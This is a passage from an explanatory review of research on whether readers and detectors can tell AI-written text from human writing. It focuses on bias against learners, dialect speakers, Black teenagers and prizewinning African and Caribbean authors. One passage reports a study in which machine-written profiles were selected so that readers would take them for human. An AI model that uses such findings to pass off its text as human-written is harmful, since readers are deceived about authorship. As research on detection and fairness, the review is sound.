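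The experimenters also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, which surely raised suspicion of all of them. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes research in which readers, even heavy users of AI, seldom suspected it in ordinary correspondence. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a recruiter or teacher already looking for AI than to someone reading an email from a colleague.

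Kadoma's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2026), gives a reason such readers may be common in hiring. Some employers forbid applicants to use AI but have no reliable way to detect it, so they often enforce the ban on suspicion alone.

### International and domestic applicants

An East Asian name doesn't show where someone is from. Jun Liu could be an American who speaks only English, and the freelancer profiles didn't state anyone's nationality. Chu, Men and colleagues (2024) made nationality explicit in *Nationality, Race, and Ethnicity Biases in and Consequences of Detecting AI-Generated Self-Presentations*. In their preregistered experiment, a nationally representative sample of 644 Americans judged personal statements for college applications. The experiment tested the effects of labels for the applicant's nationality, race and ethnicity, and of AI-sounding features in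 the text.

Linguistic style had the largest influence on whether readers suspected AI, as it did in the race and nationality experiments with freelancers. Readers were also more likely to suspect international students than domestic ones, especially when the statement contained AI-sounding features. Kadoma and colleagues found a nationality gap in the same direction among freelancers, but no sign that wordiness made it larger. However, their test for such an interaction was weak, with 272 participants.

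The effect of race depended on the nationality label. Readers were more likely to suspect Asian and Hispanic applicants when the label described them as domestic students. This may help explain why readers suspect some groups. Kadoma and colleagues offer two explanations for their own result, a stereotype that Asians are good with technology and an assumption that they are not native speakers of English. The technology stereotype does not extend easily to Hispanic applicants, but the assumption about language fits both groups. An "international" label already suggests that English is a second language, while for a domestic student the reader may infer this from race or ethnicity. That is only one possible reading, and testing it would require an experiment that tells readers which languages the applicant grew up speaking.

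Here too, readers who attributed a statement to AI thought less of its quality and authenticity. They also rated the applicant as less competent, sociable and moral, and less likely to succeed. An admissions officer who wrongly suspects a student of using AI may therefore think less of the student's character as well as the essay.

### Black teenagers' reports of false accusations

The race experiment is hard to reconcile with what American teenagers report about their teachers. Ipsos surveyed 1,045 people aged 13 to 18 in March and April 2024 for Common Sense Media's *The Dawn of the AI Era* (2024). Chambers and Kelley cite this survey, which dates from 2024, not 2023. Among Black teenagers, 20% said that a teacher had flagged their schoolwork as AI-generated when it was not, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers.

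The difference is statistically significant but imprecise. It is based on 771 of the teenagers, and if one in seven of them was Black, the 20% represents about 22 people and could be off by seven or eight points. The survey also relies on the teenagers' own reports that they had not used AI.

Detectors may have played a part, since about 70% of the flagged teenagers said their work had also gone through detection software, while 27% said it had not. *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (Klein, 2024) gives the first figure as 79%, which must be a slip, because the two figures would then total more than 100%. Klein says the explanation could be unfair software, biased teachers or both, but audits of detectors on school essays make software the less likely one.

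Participants in the freelancer experiment suspected Black freelancers slightly less often than white ones, and the margin of error makes a bias against Black freelancers of more than about two points unlikely. This does not rule out bias in other settings, since a teacher is in a very different position from someone reading a stranger's press release. The researchers chose Black names associated with high social status, and participants who saw Black and white candidates together may have taken care not to seem prejudiced. The researchers excluded anyone who correctly guessed the experiment's purpose, but others could have been careful without guessing it. Because the experiment kept the language constant, it also could not measure a teacher's reaction to the way a pupil writes.

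The amount of AI in the classroom may also matter. In the same survey, 27% of Black teenagers said teachers had asked them to use AI for help with writing, editing or organising their thoughts, compared with 11% of white and 13% of Latino teenagers. Black teenagers were also more likely to say their teachers mostly allowed it. Teachers have more occasions to suspect AI use wrongly when it is acceptable for one assignment and forbidden for the next. Common Sense Media links the accusations to the higher rate at which American schools discipline Black pupils. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it against the alternative explanation that classroom AI use differs.

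No newer figures seem to exist. *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026), based on interviews with 1,017 teenagers that spring, does not include false accusations among its ten key findings. It does report that 70% use AI for schoolwork. In the 2024 survey, 40% said they had ever used generative AI to help with a school assignment. The questions differ somewhat, but a rise of that size could have made teachers more suspicious of everyone or less inclined to treat AI use as misconduct.

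### Attempts to repeat or reduce the effect

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the freelancer experiments. Kadoma presents the same three experiments again in a dissertation and still calls the results mixed. Chu's team has planned new experiments, which Chu described in an interview with the Page Center, a research centre for ethical communication at Penn State. According to McVerry's *Nudging biases out of AI-created content*, the first will look at how readers attribute authorship, and the second will test a "nudge", a short note telling readers that people from all social and cultural groups use AI.

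Such a note could narrow the gap by making readers less suspicious of international students or more suspicious of everyone else. If the team measured only the difference between groups, the second result would count as a success even though more honest writers would be wrongly suspected. The experiment therefore needs to report false positive rates for each group, with and without the note.

No one seems to have published a version with readers outside the United States either, and the American results may not hold elsewhere. Stereotypes about who is good with technology, or whose English needs help, vary from country to country. A reader in Singapore would have little reason to see the name Jun Liu as foreign, and a reader in Nairobi might have different expectations of Brett Larsen. The materials would be easy to adapt, since only the names and photos would have to change.

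## What readers in different languages take for human

Without a name or a photo, readers have only the text to judge by, and for years many of them relied on the wrong features. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether job, dating and home-rental profiles were written by a person or a language model. Some came from real users and the rest from GPT-3-generation models that the researchers had trained to write profiles. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers paid them for correct answers (51.6%) or told them after each profile whether they were right (51.2%).

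The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so they were not just guessing. The researchers therefore compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with those that actually separated the two kinds of profile.

| Feature of the profile | Readers leaned towards | More common in profiles by |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machines |
| Repetition | Machine | Machines |
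| Grammatical errors | Machine | People |
| Long words | Machine | People |
| Rare pairs of words | Machine | People |
| "I" and "my" | Human | Neither |
| Family topics | Human | Neither |

A rule based only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. Readers noticed both, but their other beliefs cancelled most of the benefit.

Readers who mistake grammatical errors and rare word pairs for signs of machine writing could misjudge learners, whose English often contains both, and people whose dialect looks like bad grammar to an outsider. Because these features also raise perplexity, a learner's errors might make some detectors less likely to flag her writing while making readers more suspicious of it. Readers were only 5% more likely to suspect a profile with grammatical errors, and the experiments did not compare groups of writers.

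Jakesch and colleagues also showed that a machine could exploit these beliefs. They used programs trained on readers' past judgments to select machine-written profiles that readers would probably take for human. New readers judged 65.7% of those profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

### The same feature, read both ways

Some readers of the profiles took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor machine, and others as a sign of a fallible person. People still disagree about this. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from high school and university students in Vermont, along with 11,882 cases in which English Wikipedia editors tagged a page as AI-generated, about half of them with a reason. The table lists some features that people in these two groups named as signs of AI.

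| Feature | Sign of AI for some | Sign of AI for others |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Errors and strange wording | No errors at all |
| Vocabulary | Fancy or uncommon words | Plain, basic words |
| Sentences | Long and descriptive | Short and punchy |
| Manner | Too friendly | Too formal |
| Opinion | None (students) | Too much enthusiasm (Wikipedia editors) |

Individual students also contradicted themselves. One described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors. Even so, more than 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something.

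Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. Students expect a friend to have feelings and opinions, so a neutral message looks artificial. Wikipedia editors expect neutrality, so they are suspicious of praise. This explains the last row of the table well, but it explains the contradictions among students less well, since the students were answering the same questions about AI writing in general.

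If the argument is right, people who learned English in a classroom may be especially likely to be mistaken for machines. Many learners know formal English much better than the English of text messages, and some students in Vermont said that formal grammar in a casual conversation made them suspect a machine. A learner who writes to a classmate in careful, complete sentences may be using the only register she knows well.

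Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether any of the tagged pages were machine-written, so the editors may have been right most of the time. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the Wikipedia reasons largely reflect the habits of a few people. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%. Editors increasingly just linked to a community page about AI writing, which gives an accused writer little specific to dispute.

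### What feedback and practice change

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* that people can learn to tell machine writing from human writing, although the failure of feedback in the experiments with profiles had suggested they could not. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts from many genres and had it continue each one. Then 254 native speakers of Czech each judged 17 pairs of passages, with about 100 words of the machine's continuation beside about 100 words of the original. About half of them, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every pair, and the others saw their results only at the end.

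Readers without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and readers with feedback were right 65.1% of the time. The 65.1% is an average over the whole session, so it understates how accurate those readers had become by the end. If they improved steadily, they began at around 55% and were right about 75% of the time on the last pairs, according to the researchers' statistical model.

The Czech readers began with mistaken ideas about machine style. They found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. Those without feedback also seemed to expect machine prose to be formal and tightly connected, like administrative or scientific writing. This expectation sometimes led them to the right answer, but it misled them when the human text was more formal. They were also wrong more than half the time when they felt most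 confident. A teacher who feels certain about an essay but has never learned whether earlier suspicions were correct is in much the same position.

Feedback might have worked in Prague and not in the earlier experiments for at least two reasons. The Czech readers saw both texts side by side with the correct labels, which makes differences easier to spot. They were also judging text from a general-purpose chatbot, and such text has recognisable patterns that the output of a model trained only to write dating profiles may lack. No study has tested these two explanations separately.

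Some people pick up those habits at work. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half of them written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing, and they wrongly flagged slightly more than half of the human articles as machine-written. The other five often used language models to write or edit, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which was machine-written.

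The panel's vote cleared all 150 human articles, although that could happen by chance even if its actual false positive rate were as high as about 2%. Individual experts were less reliable, wrongly flagging between 1.3% and 12% of the human articles, or 5.6% on average. One expert flagged none of the 30 human articles in the first batch but nine of 30 in the second, when Claude replaced GPT-4o as the machine author. A university that relies on one experienced lecturer should therefore expect many more mistakes than the panel made.

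Two other studies found no benefit from experience. Frequent use of AI did not help the Czech readers, and Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) found that experience with ChatGPT did not predict accuracy among American teachers and students. The kind of experience may explain the difference. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day might count as a frequent user without ever studying its prose. Russell and colleagues chose people who edited AI-generated prose for a living or regularly wrote with AI. Their articles were also much longer than the Czech excerpts, which gave readers more evidence. But their group had only five people, and a larger test might find frequent users who do badly.

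Training in language or literature does not seem to be enough to tell machine writing from human writing. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (2025), humanities experts identified ChatGPT's essays slightly less accurately than medical experts did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

There is a little evidence about how well readers judge text in a second language. In a 2023 test by Biyang Guo's team, listed by Wang and colleagues, non-native speakers judged answers in English and native speakers judged answers in Chinese. People familiar with ChatGPT were right about 90% of the time in English and 93% in Chinese, while people unfamiliar with it scored 48% and 54%. Knowing the chatbot seems to have mattered far more than being a native speaker. This is only a hint, because the languages and texts also differed,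 but it suggests that a non-native lecturer need not be a worse judge than a native one.

### Accuracy in nine languages

In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy was near chance on Arabic tweets but much higher on most of the other material. Nineteen native speakers, all researchers who worked with language models, judged 16 collections of text in nine languages. In most tests they saw a human text beside a machine text and had to pick the human one. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

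| Texts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Russian news | 100% |
| English summaries of peer reviews | 99.8% |
| Hindi news | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese news | 80.3% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 50.7% |

The two Vietnamese rows show that the type of text can matter as much as the language. The researchers think Wikipedia text was hard to judge because models have seen so much of it in training. For Japanese news, their main table lists an accuracy of 86.4%, but their detailed account gives 62%. The lower figure is probably right, because it yields the published average of 87.6%, while 86.4% would yield 88.8%.

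Some of the high scores came from formatting. The machine-written Italian articles put their titles between double asterisks, and many Chinese essays by models began with the word "title". Such marks disappear when a student retypes or tidies up an essay. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove many of these signs and ask for more concrete detail and more varied writing, the same readers' average accuracy fell to 72.5%.

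Milička and colleagues cite one direct comparison between countries, in which German readers were less likely than American readers to take machine text for human. The researchers who ran the comparison suggested that models had less German than English to learn from. If so, the gap between languages may have narrowed as models improved. Where the model is named, the reader tests described here all used models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well people recognise the models of late 2026.

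Ordinary readers of Japanese did badly at telling human writing from AI writing. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed 403 adults eight short comments on government policy, one written by a member of the public and seven by different AI systems. The human comment was judged to be human by 45.2% and a machine's by 47.9%, while the rest were undecided. More readers judged the comments by OpenAI's o1 (59.3%) and Microsoft Copilot (55.1%) to be human. The paper's discussion gives the share who recognised the human comment as 31.5%, but in its table that is the share who judged Claude's comment to be human.

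The false positive rate of 47.9% comes from a single human comment. Readers might have found another comment obviously human, or even more like a machine's. They were almost evenly split on this one, yet slightly more confident in their judgments of it than of the other comments.

The same researchers showed that the human and machine comments differed measurably. They took 100 human comments and 350 machine ones and counted function words (such as particles and conjunctions), pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, and patterns within phrases. A program that combined these counts classified 99.8% of the 450 comments correctly, and its only mistake was a false positive.

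The comparison with readers is not quite fair, because the program classified each comment after training on the other 449 with their correct labels, while the readers had no labelled examples. The Czech results suggest that some practice with feedback would have helped the readers. The program was also trained on one kind of formal writing, and the test does not show how it would classify a comment by someone still learning Japanese.

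### Cultural detail as evidence of a human writer

Wang and colleagues asked their readers how they had recognized the machine-written texts. For Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Kazakh, the answers included a lack of regional, cultural and religious detail. Human-written news articles in Hindi used idioms, culturally significant phrases and words from Urdu, while the machine versions kept strictly to the topic. Human-written articles in the Kazakh Wikipedia had more references specific to Kazakhstan where the subject allowed it.

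Better prompts did little to fix this. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about Stephen King's novel *It* in Kazakh, the model credited the book to a prominent Kazakh author and made up parts of the plot. A newer model would probably avoid that error, but the example shows why local knowledge helped a reader in Kazakhstan.

Whether a detail seems human depends on what the reader knows. Suppose a student from Almaty writes an essay in English for a lecturer in Leeds and includes a translated Kazakh proverb. A Kazakh reader would recognise the proverb and take it as a sign that a person wrote the essay. The lecturer may see only an odd sentence. If he has heard that chatbots invent things, he may count the proverb against the student, because he has no quick way to tell an unfamiliar saying from a made-up one. Conversely, a chatbot's invented proverb might convince him that the writer is Kazakh.

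Writers also adjust to their readers. The student may leave out the proverb because she expects the lecturer not to understand it, and her essay then lacks the detail that would have marked it as human. A local student can mention a football club or a television programme without explaining it, because the lecturer will recognise it.

Mixing languages is an even riskier cue. Wang and colleagues name it as a sign of machine text because weaker models insert English into other languages or Chinese words into Japanese. But bilingual people routinely mix languages too. The Hindi reader took Urdu words as a sign of a person and English ones as a sign of a machine, although many Indians mix English into their Hindi every day. In Arabic news, by contrast, occasional English terms appeared in the human articles. The Arabic reader also named a mixture of dialects as a sign of the machine, which could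 count against someone who grew up in Cairo with a Moroccan parent.

None of this shows how often outsiders make such mistakes, because the readers in all nine languages judged texts in a language they knew well, mostly their own, and Wang and colleagues did not have anyone from another culture judge the same texts. The study also relied on readers' explanations of their own judgments, which are not always accurate.

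### Readers of learners' and dialect writing

Few studies have tested how readers judge writing by learners, and almost none have tested dialect. The closest work comes from schools. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues mixed ChatGPT texts with essays by students learning English. Neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could identify the ChatGPT texts, and both groups were overconfident. According to Milička and colleagues, the experienced teachers did slightly better on high-quality texts but could not classify the weaker ones, perhaps because they did not realise a chatbot can write badly on request.

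Waltzer and colleagues gave 69 teachers and 140 students pairs of essays, one by a high school student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers identified ChatGPT's essay 70% of the time and the students 62%. Well-written student essays were especially hard to tell from ChatGPT's. This suggests that learners may come under more suspicion as their English improves, particularly if the reader expects them to make mistakes.

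Neither experiment seems to have compared learners with native writers, so they can't show which group teachers wrongly suspect more often. Pindrop's audit of detectors did include both groups, but its three human judges read too few texts to show this either way. On dialect, the main evidence still comes from one person's judgments of Arabic tweets. No published experiment seems to have asked readers to tell people from machines in African American English, Singlish or Nigerian English.

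The results of Russell and colleagues do not fill this gap. All their human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had been corrected by professional editors. All nine readers described themselves as native English speakers. The sample included no unedited writing by learners and no writing chosen for its dialect, so the panel's perfect record on human articles applies only to professionally edited American journalism.

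The experts' explanations suggest which other writers might be at risk. When the experts mistook human writing for AI, about 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically a word such as "delve" or "crucial" that they associated with AI. Writers whose teachers encouraged such words would be misjudged more often. The experts also knew that people make more grammatical errors than chatbots do, whereas the non-experts believed the opposite. Experts might therefore be less likely to misjudge a learner who makes mistakes, and non-experts less likely to misjudge one who writes correct, formal English.

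An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Learners, dialect speakers and other native writers would answer the same questions under the same conditions, and a chatbot would imitate each group. Readers from several countries, some with experience of chatbots and some without, would then judge the texts without seeing names. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 independent judgments of human texts per group, and somewhat more if each reader judged many texts. Russell and colleagues paid about $4,900 for more than 1,700 judgments, each with a written explanation.

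## Kenyan, Trinidadian and Zimbabwean writers accused of using AI

Experienced readers of machine text watch for certain words and sentence patterns, and some schools teach children to use them. Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, described this kind of schooling in a December 2025 essay. A client had asked him to rewrite a proposal he had spent days on, this time with a more human touch, because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang answered that ChatGPT writes like him, or more precisely, like the millions of people who had the same education.

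For Olang's generation, the forty-minute English composition in the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education could decide who got into a good secondary school. Teachers drilled students to open with a proverb, write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", and return to the proverb at the end. Olang traces this style to the English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters, which independent Kenya kept as the language of universities and good jobs.

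Olang claims that educated Kenyan English resembles ChatGPT's. His explanation is that language models learned from old books, academic papers and legal documents, and so picked up the same formal English that Kenyan schools preserved. The resemblance could be real even if this explanation is wrong.

It is plausible that Kenyan school compositions resemble chatbot writing, especially in their balanced sentences, linking phrases and points that come in threes, but nobody seems to have measured this. A test would compare Kenyan compositions from before 2022 with compositions by pupils elsewhere and a chatbot's attempts at the same titles.

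Olang is less convincing on why detectors would flag such writing. He says Kenyan pupils learned to write with low perplexity and little variation between sentences, but phrases such as "ambled nonchalantly" would raise perplexity. He also cites the research on non-native writers, although the learners in the Stanford test had a small vocabulary, which is the opposite problem. Smirnov's finding that a detector flagged formal essays by native speakers fits Olang's case better.

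### Where "delve" came from

The best evidence on the causal claim comes from research on single words. "Delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 such words and looked for the reason models overuse them, but found no evidence that the training data was responsible.

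Their comparison of models was consistent with another cause, human feedback. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers ask people to compare answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. The first study did not establish whether feedback was the cause, partly because readers in an online experiment seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words. In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward imitated the feedback procedure and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words.

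This counts against Olang's explanation, at least for vocabulary. If training on formal books were enough, a model should overuse these words before anyone rates its answers. But Olang's examples are mostly connecting words such as "furthermore" and habits of sentence structure, and old books may explain some of those.

Others have proposed a more direct link with Africa. Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian in 2024 that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English and that African workers who rated answers had passed it on. The little known about the raters gives this idea weak support. When OpenAI surveyed 19 of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. One rater was Zimbabwean, and none was Kenyan or Nigerian. The survey was very small and covered one early model, and companies seldom publish such figures.

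Kenyan writers' prose may resemble a chatbot's even if the two styles have no shared origin. Examiners marking compositions and raters scoring chatbot answers both have to judge quickly, and both may reward prose that looks learned at a glance.

### Jamir Nazir and the Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation's annual prize for an unpublished story has five regional winners, one of whom becomes the overall winner. On 13 May 2026 the foundation named Jamir Nazir, a little-known Trinidadian writer, as the winner for the Caribbean. His story, "The Serpent in the Grove", is about a man in rural Trinidad who tries and fails to kill his wife. The regional award came with £2,500 and publication by the British literary magazine Granta.

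The accusations began on 18 May. According to Pangram (2026), the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted on X that the story was full of obvious signs of AI, such as sentences built on "not X, not Y, but Z". Another user ran it through Pangram's detector, which flagged all of it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, then posted on Bluesky that a fully AI-generated story seemed to have won. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in the story's 3,385 words and asked how many would be too many.

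People also looked into Nazir himself and found a suspiciously smooth portrait and LinkedIn posts in which he praised AI. Kevin Jared Hosein, the Caribbean winner in 2015, says Nazir admitted that AI had altered the portrait. Hosein argued that someone willing to mislead the Foundation about his face might also mislead it about his story. The posts and the portrait make it more believable that Nazir used AI to write the story, but many people who retouch a portrait write their own fiction.

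Readers ran the other winning stories through Pangram too. It flagged all of the story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and most of the one by Sharon Aruparayil of India. The Atlantic's *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026) reports that Aruparayil denied using AI at any stage. She said she had time-stamped drafts but declined to share them.

Granta asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story, and it replied that a human had almost certainly not written the story unaided. The reply added little evidence, because a chatbot's opinion comes with no measured false positive rate. Sigrid Rausing of Granta said that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that perhaps nobody would ever know. The magazine later ended its partnership with the prize, whose winners it had published since 2012.

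The Foundation at first relied on trust. It asked the writers to confirm again that they had not used AI, and they did. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, told The Atlantic that detectors make mistakes and that using one would mean giving work to an AI product without the authors' permission.

As criticism continued, the Foundation asked the regional winners for evidence. It examined their drafts, time-stamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that they had not used AI to create the winning stories, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Nazir then won the overall prize, which had 7,806 entries. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported his win on 30 June.

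Nazir said he wrote six or seven drafts, often by dictating into his phone. He told the Observer that chronic health conditions make long typing sessions impossible. The phone showed him only a few lines at a time, so he polished each line before moving on. This might help explain why the story reads as a string of separate striking sentences, which was one of the critics' complaints. It does not explain Pangram's result, since nobody seems to have tested the detector on dictated fiction.

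### Simbarashe Kundizeza and the Caine Prize

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026. In his story, "The Blue Fighter", a civil servant leaves his job and spends money on exotic fish while hyperinflation ruins the family. Kundizeza says he drew parts of the story from his own life.

This time the suspicion began with a detector. An editor at The Atlantic ran the story through Pangram because of the earlier disputes over prizes, according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026). Pangram flagged almost all of it, clearing only the lines that Kundizeza quoted from another writer's poem. The magazine asked the journalist Vauhini Vara to investigate, and her article appeared the following weekend. Vara also judged the prose herself and wrote that the narrator had the personality of a chatbot.

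The magazine's team then scanned other work by Kundizeza and the stories of all previous Caine winners. Pangram labelled every one fully human, so it does not flag everything Kundizeza writes. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports his reply on X that writers do not work from one template and can improve a great deal in five years or more. A real change of style or the use of a chatbot could explain the difference.

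Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board, told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine". She also said she would believe Kundizeza if he told her he was being truthful, especially as his accusers were outsiders. Her response was humane, but it was awkward for her to say this before the organisation she heads had carried out its review.

The Caine Prize's review included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, which first published the story, according to a statement of 11 November on the prize's *Press* page. An independent forensic investigator also analysed the metadata of his drafts, such as when each file was created and changed. He had made four Word documents before submitting the story, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The work ran from April to June 2025 and included long exchanges with the poet who had inspired it.

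The board found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stood. From 2027, publishers who submit stories and shortlisted writers will have to make declarations about AI. Kundizeza said he was relieved and that the inquiry had been unnecessary, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026).

### What drafts can prove

A draft history is strong evidence against one kind of cheating, asking a chatbot for a story and submitting the result. Someone who does this will usually have a single file, a short editing time and no abandoned paragraphs, while a person who spends weeks on a story leaves a much fuller record.

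The evidence does less to rule out a writer who copied from a chatbot in another window and revised for days. The four files show the text at only four moments, and the total editing time shows how long someone worked on a document but not where the words came from. The dates would settle the matter if the drafts were older than ChatGPT, but by April 2025 chatbots could already write fluent fiction. Kundizeza's exchanges with the poet may be better evidence than the files, because the poet presumably has copies too and a forger would need the poet's help.

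To see how a detector's flag and a set of drafts can be weighed together, suppose, with invented numbers, that one prizewinner in twenty has a chatbot write the story, the detector flags 95% of such stories, and 90% of honest writers can produce convincing drafts.

| Detector's false positive rate | AI users with convincing drafts | Chance of AI use after the flag | Chance after the flag and the drafts |
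|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 83% | 53% |
| 1% | 2% | 83% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 18% |
| 5% | 2% | 50% | 2% |

The drafts always support the writer's case, but how strongly depends on how easily someone who used AI could fake them, which nobody seems to have measured. If one AI user in five could do it, a reader who trusts the detector could reasonably remain unsure after the review, whereas if hardly any could, that reader should be almost sure that the writer didn't use AI. The prize organisers had good reason to keep the awards, because they needed strong evidence to withdraw one. Their findings don't prove that the stories contain no machine-written sentences, and outsiders can't inspect the drafts.

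Requiring drafts also disadvantages honest writers who compose by hand, share a computer or overwrite the same file, because they may have little to show. Global Voices suggests that someone who can discuss and defend a piece of work probably wrote it. Questioning authors in person would help many of these writers, though some good writers explain their work badly and a well-prepared impostor might be convincing.

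### Pangram and the earlier winners

Vara's earlier article, on the Commonwealth dispute, contains the best available check on the detector. She asked Jenna Russell, who had led the study of expert readers and was by then a research scientist at Pangram, to scan the prize's winners since 2012. Longreads (2026) reprints the results. Pangram flagged the three stories from 2026 and 88% of the text of "Descend", a 2025 winner by the Vincentian Canadian writer Chanel Sutherland. All the flagged stories that Pangram lists are from 2025 and 2026.

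Neither Pangram nor The Atlantic gives the total number of stories. With five regional winners a year from 2012 to 2022, there should be 55 from before ChatGPT existed. A flag on any of those would almost certainly have been an error, and there were none. To find the highest false positive rate that fits this result, let p be the rate and look for the value at which 55 clean results in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

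(1 − p)⁵⁵ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/55 ≈ 5.5%

This rough upper bound, at 95% confidence, rules out the idea that Pangram routinely misclassifies this kind of fiction as machine text. If the detector wrongly flagged one such story in five, the chance of 55 clean results would be about one in 200,000. But a 2% error rate would produce 55 clean results about a third of the time. At that rate, screening all 7,806 entries for a prize could wrongly flag around 150 writers.

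The bound is much looser for any one region. With only 11 Caribbean winners before ChatGPT, the true rate for Caribbean prize fiction could be as high as 24%. The upper bound for African fiction is about 9%, because at least 22 of the 25 earlier Caine winners should also predate ChatGPT, in addition to the 11 African winners of the Commonwealth prize.

Unpublished's *The Real Scandal Isn’t That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* argues that the scan makes it harder to dismiss the flags as a misreading of non-western styles. This is fair, because the older winners came from the same parts of the world. Chance alone is also a poor explanation. If the false positive rate were 5% and errors were independent, three or more of the five winners would be falsely flagged only about once in 900 years of the prize.

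They may not have been, because the same panel chose all five stories. If the judges of 2026 all liked a style that the detector tends to flag, the errors would cluster. The older stories may also have been an easy test, since published prize stories could have been among the older human texts used to train Pangram. If so, the detector might classify them as human because it had trained on them, which it could not have done with new stories.

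Writers may also have changed. People who read a lot of chatbot prose could pick up its habits, and some use software that corrects or smooths their sentences. In the test on scientific abstracts, Pangram flagged most of the human texts that Gemini had edited. A flagged story could therefore be a human draft that a chatbot polished. Many prizes would forbid that, but it differs from submitting a story that a chatbot wrote. The scan of old winners cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Vara acknowledged that its results might be badly flawed.

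### The charge of a formula

Some critics cared more about why "The Serpent in the Grove" won than about who wrote it. The New Statesman (2026) said the real trouble was that the story reads like AI, and blamed judges who admired it. Marlon James, the Jamaican novelist who won the Booker Prize, mocked a line in which a girl smiles "like sunrise over a sink".

The critic Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices quotes, argued that literary institutions expect postcolonial fiction to have a dense atmosphere, with landscape, labour and endurance. A language model produces the most probable version of such fiction, so it can easily supply what the institutions reward. On this view, a writer who doesn't use AI but has learned what wins prizes could also sound like a machine.

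ML Kejera, a Gambian writer on the prize's 2020 shortlist, worried that this applied to his own story and reread every winner since 2012. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) reports that most of the stories are reflective literary fiction with little plot, and that they get to the point within two paragraphs. He attributes the quick openings to first readers having hundreds of entries to judge. But the winners also include a story told backwards, several with magical or surreal elements, and a science fiction story, and he concludes that they are far too varied to follow a formula.

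Kejera has a personal stake in that answer, but Pangram's results partly support him. If the prize had long rewarded prose that resembles a chatbot's, the detector should have flagged some of the winners from before 2023, and it flagged none. This doesn't refute all of Abushouk's argument, because a story can have a predictable subject and setting without sentences that resemble a machine's. But it does suggest that whatever triggered the detector in 2026 was new to the winning stories.

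Readers can also mistake unfamiliarity for a sign of AI. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* complains that critics lumped real features of machine prose together with phrases they did not know. Vara's article on Kundizeza runs a related risk. According to Kejera, it cited the story's stereotypes about African life, which are common among outsiders, as supporting evidence of AI use. A chatbot might well produce them, but so might a Zimbabwean author writing for an international prize, and a reader would need to know Zimbabwe well to say which details are stereotypes. Nhlandla Duba, a Zimbabwean linguist who studies English literature in Pretoria, thought the story sounded human.

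### Who gets checked

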